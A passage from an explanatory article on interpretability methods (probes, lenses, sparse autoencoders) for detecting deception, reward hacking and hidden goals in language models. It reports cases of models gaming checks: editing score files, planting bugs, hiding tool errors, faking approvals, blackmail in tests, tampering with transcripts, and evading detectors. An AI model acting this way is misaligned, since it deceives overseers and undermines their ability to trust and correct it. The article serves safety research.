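In the two-number example, removing the direction (0, 1) would turn (5, 2) into (5, 0), and no linear probe could then detect the model's cheating. In a real model, another probe can usually find traces of the property along other directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the edited model still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before editing, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time.

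| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
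| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes easily found phrase boundaries, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information, however, worsened them far more than removing random directions did.

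The largest drop in the table, for grammatical relations, is less informative than it looks because Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of 768 directions to remove them, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage. The result for phrase boundaries is also limited, because BERT's input in this experiment included the words it was predicting. When the researchers masked those words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries caused a drop of 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with less than half a point for random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer used them by the last one.

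A check on the coding model's goal would need the same kind of test, because a model could encode the answer that would pass the faulty April test without acting on that answer. Later methods such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, make more targeted edits.

### Searching for what a model takes to be true

All of these probes need labels. People can supply them for grammar, but a probe trained on statements that people have marked as true or false might learn what people believe rather than what is true, and it can't be trained on questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a probe that needs no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

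It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activation for each version, and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from the "Yes" versions and the average of all the "No" activations from the "No" versions. This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the word at the end. A linear probe then gives the probability that each version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of:

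L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one probability is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputting 0.5 twice gives 0.25. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85, which counts as "Yes".

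CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. CCS beat direct questioning on four of the five models and did 2 points worse on the other. The loss cannot be used to tell which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each group treated as true in turn and kept the better result.

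One experiment with CCS tried to make models say false things by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. These examples had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations was 82.1% without the wrong examples and 83.8% with them. This suggests that the model still encoded the right answers while giving wrong ones, a gap between knowledge and output that TruthfulQA could not measure.

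The CCS loss is not specific to truth, though. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for all others, is always consistent and confident, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe can express it.

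The researchers then tested what training finds in practice. They had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and made altered prompts by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. CCS identified the sentiment well on the original prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods of finding groups in the activations also separated the prompts by the added word.

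Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so a second experiment inserted an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on the questions those views affected. With an instruction-trained version of the model T5, the opinion had to be repeated emphatically several times before the result was as clear.

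Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to face the same difficulty, because a model that predicts text must represent what many different people believe. The difficulty also applies to goals. The statements "this program does what the description asks" and "this program will pass the tests" both have consistent negations, and when the tests are sound, both are true of the same programs. CCS would then have no basis for selecting the first over the second.

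### Deception probes and their false alarms

More recent work has mostly gone back to training probes on labelled examples of honest and deceptive text. These probes are difficult to transfer to new situations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations, using role-playing scenarios that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used in 2025. On a model's report about simulated insider trading, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706. The researchers then used a language model to describe what the main directions of variation in the activations encoded, and kept only the promising ones, which raised the AUROC to 0.881. For sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, the same procedure raised it only from 0.606 to 0.662. A greedy search over the directions reached 0.832, so the activations contained a usable signal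 that the probe did not learn to use from the training examples.

The *Aletheia retrospective*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, covers a contest between lie-detection methods. It reports that each of five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, tending to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. EleutherAI had more success using a second language model as a judge, which could draw on the context of the conversation and its own knowledge of the facts. Judges also have trouble in new settings. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in unfamiliar cases, language models fine-tuned to detect lies barely beat models that had only been given instructions.

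A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms to be useful. At the 2% rate, a detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% of cases. Even that rate is high for an agent that takes many steps. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of causing at least one.

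Gemini produced the transcripts, but the researchers obtained the activations by replaying those transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe therefore detected that GLM encoded something about falsification while reading Gemini's text. This can help an auditor, but it is not evidence of what Gemini represented when it acted.

The labels are a problem for every method. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that many of the obstacles would equally affect a black-box detector that asks a model whether it has just lied. As *Did you lie?* explains, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the new claim, or might produce it as a reflex. In that study, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute examined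 seven families of models trained to be dishonest and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Such models may not be lying, so a probe's failure to flag a lie may not be an error, and a probe that does flag one may have detected something else. Cooney and colleagues built 13 replacement models whose chains of thought confirm the hidden belief.

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 compared ways of detecting lies across five settings. According to its summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, asking a model in a separate conversation whether its own statement was a lie gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, without any probe. Models trained to lie in one context evidently did not keep up the deception in another. A model with a coherent reason to deceive might well keep it up, so strong results from simpler methods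 like this one may not carry over to such a model.

Developers might also want to train models against a detector, rewarding text that the detector classes as honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this reduced deception under certain conditions, including that the detector catches a high proportion of lies and that training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Under other conditions, models can learn to evade the detector. A high detection rate is hard to achieve, given how many cases the *AgentDecept* probe missed at a strict threshold.

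### Reward hacking in Kimi, GLM and Qwen

The most direct attempt to use probes on the problem of proxy goals was *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models of the time, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

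These rates depend heavily on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire describes models that recognised they were in an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests, or copied a solution word for word from memory despite being told to solve the problem themselves. Copying breaks an explicit instruction, so it fits the usual definition well. Reasoning about hidden tests is more ambiguous, because a conscientious programmer might do it too. The 96% figure does not imply that a model broke into the grader or disabled the tests in nearly every run.

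To look for an internal signal, the researchers wrote simple code examples and took the difference of means, as in the first formula above. One check on whether the resulting direction represented more than a quirk of those examples was to run ordinary internet text through the model and see which passages scored highest. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests but not in normal use, and another was about a machine-learning system that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible signal. Neither passage resembles the original code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents a general concept of gaming a measure. Goodfire also associates the direction with cheating and avoiding detection.

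But in both cases the model was only reading about cheating. The direction responds to the topic, just as the first probe in the two-number example responded to the news summary. It can still be useful as a monitor, since an agent working on a programming task has little reason to think about Goodhart's law unless something of the kind is going on. But a high score is ambiguous in some important cases. For example, an agent that notices a leaked answer key and decides not to use it must also represent the possibility of cheating. Goodfire puts the word "know" in quotation marks, and the evidence supports the cautious reading that the models encode the concept when they hack. It is still unclear whether the concept contributes to the hacking.

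The obvious alternative to a probe is a language model that monitors the chain of thought. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that its probes caught cases of reward hacking that such monitors missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. Probes may have an advantage because newer models seem better able to control what they write in their reasoning. Goodfire also notes that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Still, probes can miss cases that a chain-of-thought monitor catches, and the comparison is informative only if both raise false alarms equally often.

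Independent studies give partial support. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues set nine tasks, such as predicting a model's future actions from its reasoning, on which a GPT-5.2 monitor did poorly in unfamiliar settings. Probes often did better than the monitor in those settings, but so did a simple word-counting method, and no method was best throughout. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* applies linear classifiers to activations one token at a time, so a monitor could respond before the model finishes its answer.

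Probes may be unnecessary when misbehavior is easy to detect. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a planted bug in the program that checked its arithmetic. Probes detected the exploit almost perfectly, but so did searching the output for telltale strings. The small model learned only crude hacks that were obvious from its answers, not the subtler ones that a probe might have helped detect.

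## Lenses that translate intermediate layers into words

A lens is a fixed mapping that turns any intermediate activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Unlike a probe, which can only detect a property that someone has thought of and collected examples for, a lens needs no labels, and its highest-scoring tokens can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. If the coding model works out what the tests will check before it writes a program, a lens might show words such as "test" or "score" at that point.

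### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blogger took the steps that turn GPT-2's last residual-stream vector into a prediction and applied them to earlier layers. If hₗ is the residual stream at layer l and U is the unembedding matrix, then:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling, and "logits" are the scores that go into softmax. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

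One of the test passages was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2's top guess at an earlier layer was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", an earlier guess was "million", but the model finally predicted a comma. The first layers usually gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. A fairly good guess formed somewhere in the middle layers, and the later layers refined it.

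The logit lens works because layers only add to the stream, so they tend to keep using the same coordinates. But they don't have to. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, and the lens would then produce gibberish. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) report a similar problem with two other families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, for which the logit lens gave no plausible predictions. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, they could not interpret the lens's readings before layer 21. They attribute this to "representational drift", meaning that the way a model represents a feature changes from layer to layer.

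### The tuned lens

Their solution was to learn a correction for each layer while leaving the model itself unchanged:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the trained lens more reliable than the logit lens and better at predicting the model's output.

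Predicting the output is the wrong target for a check on goals, though. If the coding model is about to return 31 for April, a lens that reads "31" at every layer adds nothing to the answer itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the output early. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens read "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars", but only in the upper layers, and below those it gave fragments such as "vah". In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better only because of the constant bₗ, which is the same for every text.

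### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third lens in July 2026, based on cause and effect. It measures how a tiny nudge to the residual stream at layer l and token t would change the final layer's vector, both at that token and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Averaging the Jacobians over tokens and over 1,000 ordinary texts gives one square matrix for each layer:

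Jₗ = average of ∂f(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over all t′ ≥ t and all texts

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here f(t′) is the final-layer vector at token t′. If Jₗ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

In an invented model, each activation has two numbers. At the final layer, the first raises the score of "piano" and the second raises the score of "spider". But a middle layer stores "spider" in the first number, and later layers move it to the second. Given a middle-layer activation of (3, 0), the logit lens outputs "piano". Raising the first number by 0.1 in the middle layer raises the second by 0.1 at the final layer, so the Jacobian lens converts (3, 0) to (0, 3) and outputs "spider".

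*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. When the model read the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it as the top word from layer 22 to layer 24.

The Jacobian lens also gives each vocabulary token its own direction at every layer, the corresponding row of UJₗ. Gurnee and colleagues claim that these directions pick out the concepts a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. The lens averages across texts because the Jacobian for a single text would mix this general tendency with that text's particular use of the concept. It includes later tokens because a model may recall a concept well before using it. *A review of Anthropic's global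 workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and recalls "basketball" long before it needs the word. The reviewer attributes most of the measured improvement over the logit lens to these later tokens.

In the middle layers, about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and together account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, though Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious.

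### Swapping, injecting and removing concepts

A word in the readings could be a by-product that the model never uses, just like a property that a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another. If v₁ and v₂ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", they split the activation into parts along the two directions and a remainder r, and swapped the amounts:

h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + r becomes h′ = b·v₁ + a·v₂ + r

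Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap, it answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction.

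The same swap can affect several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Success varied a lot by subject. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between numbers worked in none of 48. Across all four subjects, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 of 192 at double strength.

In another experiment, the researchers built probes without the lens and split each probe's direction for an intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is fairly strong evidence that the lens finds the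 part of a representation that the model reasons with, at least for factual questions.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models can report these concepts. They told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" while it read the message. The model named the implanted concept in most trials. It did not start writing "lightning" elsewhere, so the direction was not simply making it say the word.

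Finally, they removed the ten most active directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could then keep the intermediate steps in its written text.

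### What the lens showed in alignment audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests and to two model organisms. The lens could find the words in the table whether or not they appeared in the model's output.

| Model | Situation | Words in the readings | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Reads emails that give it a motive and the means to blackmail an executive | "leverage", "threat", "survival"; also "fake", "fictional" | Removing the words about artificiality changed its behaviour |
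| Opus 4.5 | Reads fabricated search results, then ignores them in its answer | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Fails to find a software bug, so plants one | "panic", "fake" | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Edits a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Replaces a tool's wrong result without saying so | "hiding", "secret" | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Passes off another agent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | None |
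| Model organism that hacks rewards | Receives ordinary coding requests | "fake", "secretly", "trick" | Comparison with a model without the flaw |
| Model organism that panders to reward models | Receives ordinary questions | "reward", "bias" | Comparison with a model without the goal |

In the blackmail test, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour, but evidently not the only one, since the model still refused in 93% of runs. The invited reviewer is less sure what the intervention did, because removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and what it writes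 affects what it does next. The reviewer still expects that recognising the test does make blackmail less likely, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

The four Opus 4.6 cases, from its pre-release audit, provide weaker evidence. The transcript already shows that the model edited the score file. The lens also shows that the model represented the edit as manipulation while making it, which counts against an innocent mistake. It doesn't show why the model tried to raise the score, or whether the concept of manipulation influenced the edit.

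The model organisms are closer to the problem of proxy goals. Anthropic trained one of them, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that grade it and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words read from this model at the start of its answers, even for "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for the comparison model on any prompt, and the logit lens found neither in the model organism. This is encouraging, because nothing in the question refers to a grader. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have had to notice them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

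Gurnee and colleagues used 40 coding prompts to compare the reward-hacking model at several stages of training. When the prompt requested a program that validates credit-card numbers, the readings included "code" and "request" for the unflawed model, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the flawed versions. The last three words were already present after the model had trained on documents describing reward hacks, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthened them, and later safety training only partly removed them. The readings may therefore reflect the content of those documents as well as the model's disposition to hack.

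A training experiment gives better evidence that such concepts can affect honesty. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22, but left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

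### Results on open models

Anthropic released the method's code, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets anyone try it on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families. Researchers have begun to use the method routinely. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, uses it to describe what a given direction makes a model more likely to say.

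In the invited review's reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answers worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concepts on some questions. Those cases also fit a simpler explanation, in which "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness and the model takes no separate intermediate step. The reviewer still considers the overall evidence for intermediate concepts strong, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

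A commenter on the review reported testing whether the released lens for Qwen 2.5 7B could detect the model silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the lens may not have added much to reading the transcript.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports worse results on two small models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next word in all 11 layers tested on the smaller model and in 22 of 23 on the larger one. This is limited evidence against the lens, because Gurnee and colleagues did not design it to predict the next word and also found it the worst of the three at doing so. In the replication, however, it also did worse on words up to five tokens ahead,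 where one might expect it to have an advantage. The replication did not test whether the lens could find unspoken intermediate concepts, but its results suggest that nobody should assume the method works on every model.

### What a list of words leaves out

The basic lens can only show concepts that are written as a single token. "Blackmail" appeared in the readings as "black", and a person had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that covers about 12,700 whole words, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the model's answer instead of the intermediate steps.

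Even whole words don't show how concepts relate to each other. "Reward" and "bias" fit both a model trying to exploit a biased grader and one trying not to. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator the readings from a transcript in which Opus 4.6 saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. The readings included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the investigator couldn't tell from these whether the model had registered that its answer earned the reward. It scored 4.5 out of 10, compared with 10 for an investigator whose tool described activations in sentences, although the benchmark took its correct answers from that tool's earlier findings.

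Each reading also covers only one layer and one token. A long transcript produces thousands of word lists, some of which make no sense to a human reader. A concept may appear at a comma and disappear a few words later, so an auditor has to decide where to look or automate the search.

The lens's most serious gap as a check on goals is that it misses processing the model doesn't put into a form it could verbalise. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens's readings, and swapping the directions that represent numbers didn't move the line breaks. Numbers appeared only when someone asked the model how long a line was. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become similarly automatic with enough training. A coding model that had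 learned to satisfy tests through a collection of habits might then do so without "test" or "reward" ever appearing in the lens.

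## Sparse features, and what fine-tuning changes in them

The Jacobian lens misses whatever a model isn't ready to put into words, such as the line lengths represented in Sonnet 4.5. A complete inventory of an activation's contents would include these too. If each neuron stood for one recognisable concept, the simplest inventory would be a list of the model's neurons.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

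Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from October 2023, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A better-known neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

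To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and look for what the passages that activate the neuron most have in common. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this can produce an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, because a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset they used to label it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite this result as one reason the field moved away from neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to both legal threats and Korean text. If researchers used only English court documents, its top passages would all be threats, and they would have no evidence that the label "legal threats" was incomplete. An auditor who labels neurons on test prompts and then relies on those labels in deployment could be misled in the same way.

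For several years, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition. It holds that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons gives each concept a direction that runs across several neurons, and lets these directions overlap. Each neuron therefore takes part in representing many concepts. This works because any one text involves few of the concepts a model represents, so overlapping directions seldom interfere. It works better in larger networks because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

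A hypothetical layer with two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. "Calendars" has the direction (1, 0), "Korean text" has (0, 1) and "legal threats" has (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for calendars and legal threats, and the second for Korean text and legal threats, so neither neuron has a single meaning, although each direction does.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

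A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover such directions from a model's activations. Researchers train it separately and leave the language model unchanged. In a basic version, an encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so the decoder's output is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise:

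L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much this matters. (The column lengths have to stay fixed, or the network could make every fᵢ tiny and the columns enormous.)

In the two-neuron layer, let h be (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly as 3 units of "calendars" plus 4 of "Korean text", or as 5 units of "legal threats". With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one concept. This assumes that few concepts are present at once. A Korean web page about calendars would produce the same activation, and the autoencoder would wrongly decode it as a legal threat. Such coincidences should be rarer when activations have thousands of numbers.

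Some autoencoders enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the strongest features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used one for Llama 3.1 8B. It has about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation, and 64 of them are active at any token.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each feature most and writes a short label. Researchers can also compare the feature's direction with the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, to see which words it promotes, or steer the model with the feature and observe how its output changes. A label based only on the top passages can make a feature seem to represent a simpler concept than it does, as Bolukbasi et al. found with neurons.

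### A persona inside GPT-4o

An SAE for a large model can have millions of features, far too many for an auditor to read. Model diffing compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so the auditor needs to read only the features that changed.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied this at OpenAI to a puzzling result by Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. As with the coding model, the training data fit more than one aim. A model can produce insecure code because it has learned to write bad code, or because it has learned to act like someone who wants to harm the user.

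Wang and colleagues first checked how general the effect was. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any one field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

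Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also made it misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented. Some of the retrained models wrote in their chains of thought about playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", which hinted at this.

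The researchers then looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of its pre-training text. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 test prompts and recorded each feature's average strength.
2. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased them, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
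3. They steered with each of these features, replacing h with h + αdᵢ at every token. A positive α adds the feature to the original GPT-4o, and a negative one takes it away from a misaligned model. They limited α so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

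Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pre-training text, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make wrong car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on that advice strengthens one, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. The steering results in both directions are strong causal evidence for this, but no single character explains everything a fine-tuned model does. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had a mix of misbehaviours that matched any single feature.

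Two other results bear on whether such features could reveal a problem before behaviour does. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became measurable only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model they had trained to hack its rewards on real coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test too, but it was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight on other tests. Of the models in these experiments, it is the most similar to the coding model with the faulty April test. The feature's increased activity doesn't show that the persona caused the reward hacking, but it would have given an auditor a reason to test the model further.

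Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, it occurred often, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that elicit misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features remained among the top 100. But the steering step still needed a test for the misbehaviour.

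### Features that changed and features that matter

A feature can become much stronger without causing the behaviour under investigation. If all the bad advice is short and confident, fine-tuning may strengthen features for short, confident answers, whether or not they contribute to malice. OpenAI's first method could therefore select 1,000 irrelevant features and leave out the important ones. It also needed two closely related models, one with the problem and one without.

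Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed both problems with a method that works on a single model. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable. For each feature, they wanted to know how much less likely the misaligned answer would have been if the feature had stayed at its average level. An exact calculation needs a separate run for every feature, and their SAE had about 2 million. So they estimated the effect from the gradient:

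δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

In this formula, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each number of a would affect the loss. The loss is higher when the answer is less likely. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then δ = −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.6. A feature that is 10 units above its average but doesn't influence the answer scores 0, even though a simple comparison of activations would rank it first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the score for the acceptable answer, and averaged again over all pairs.

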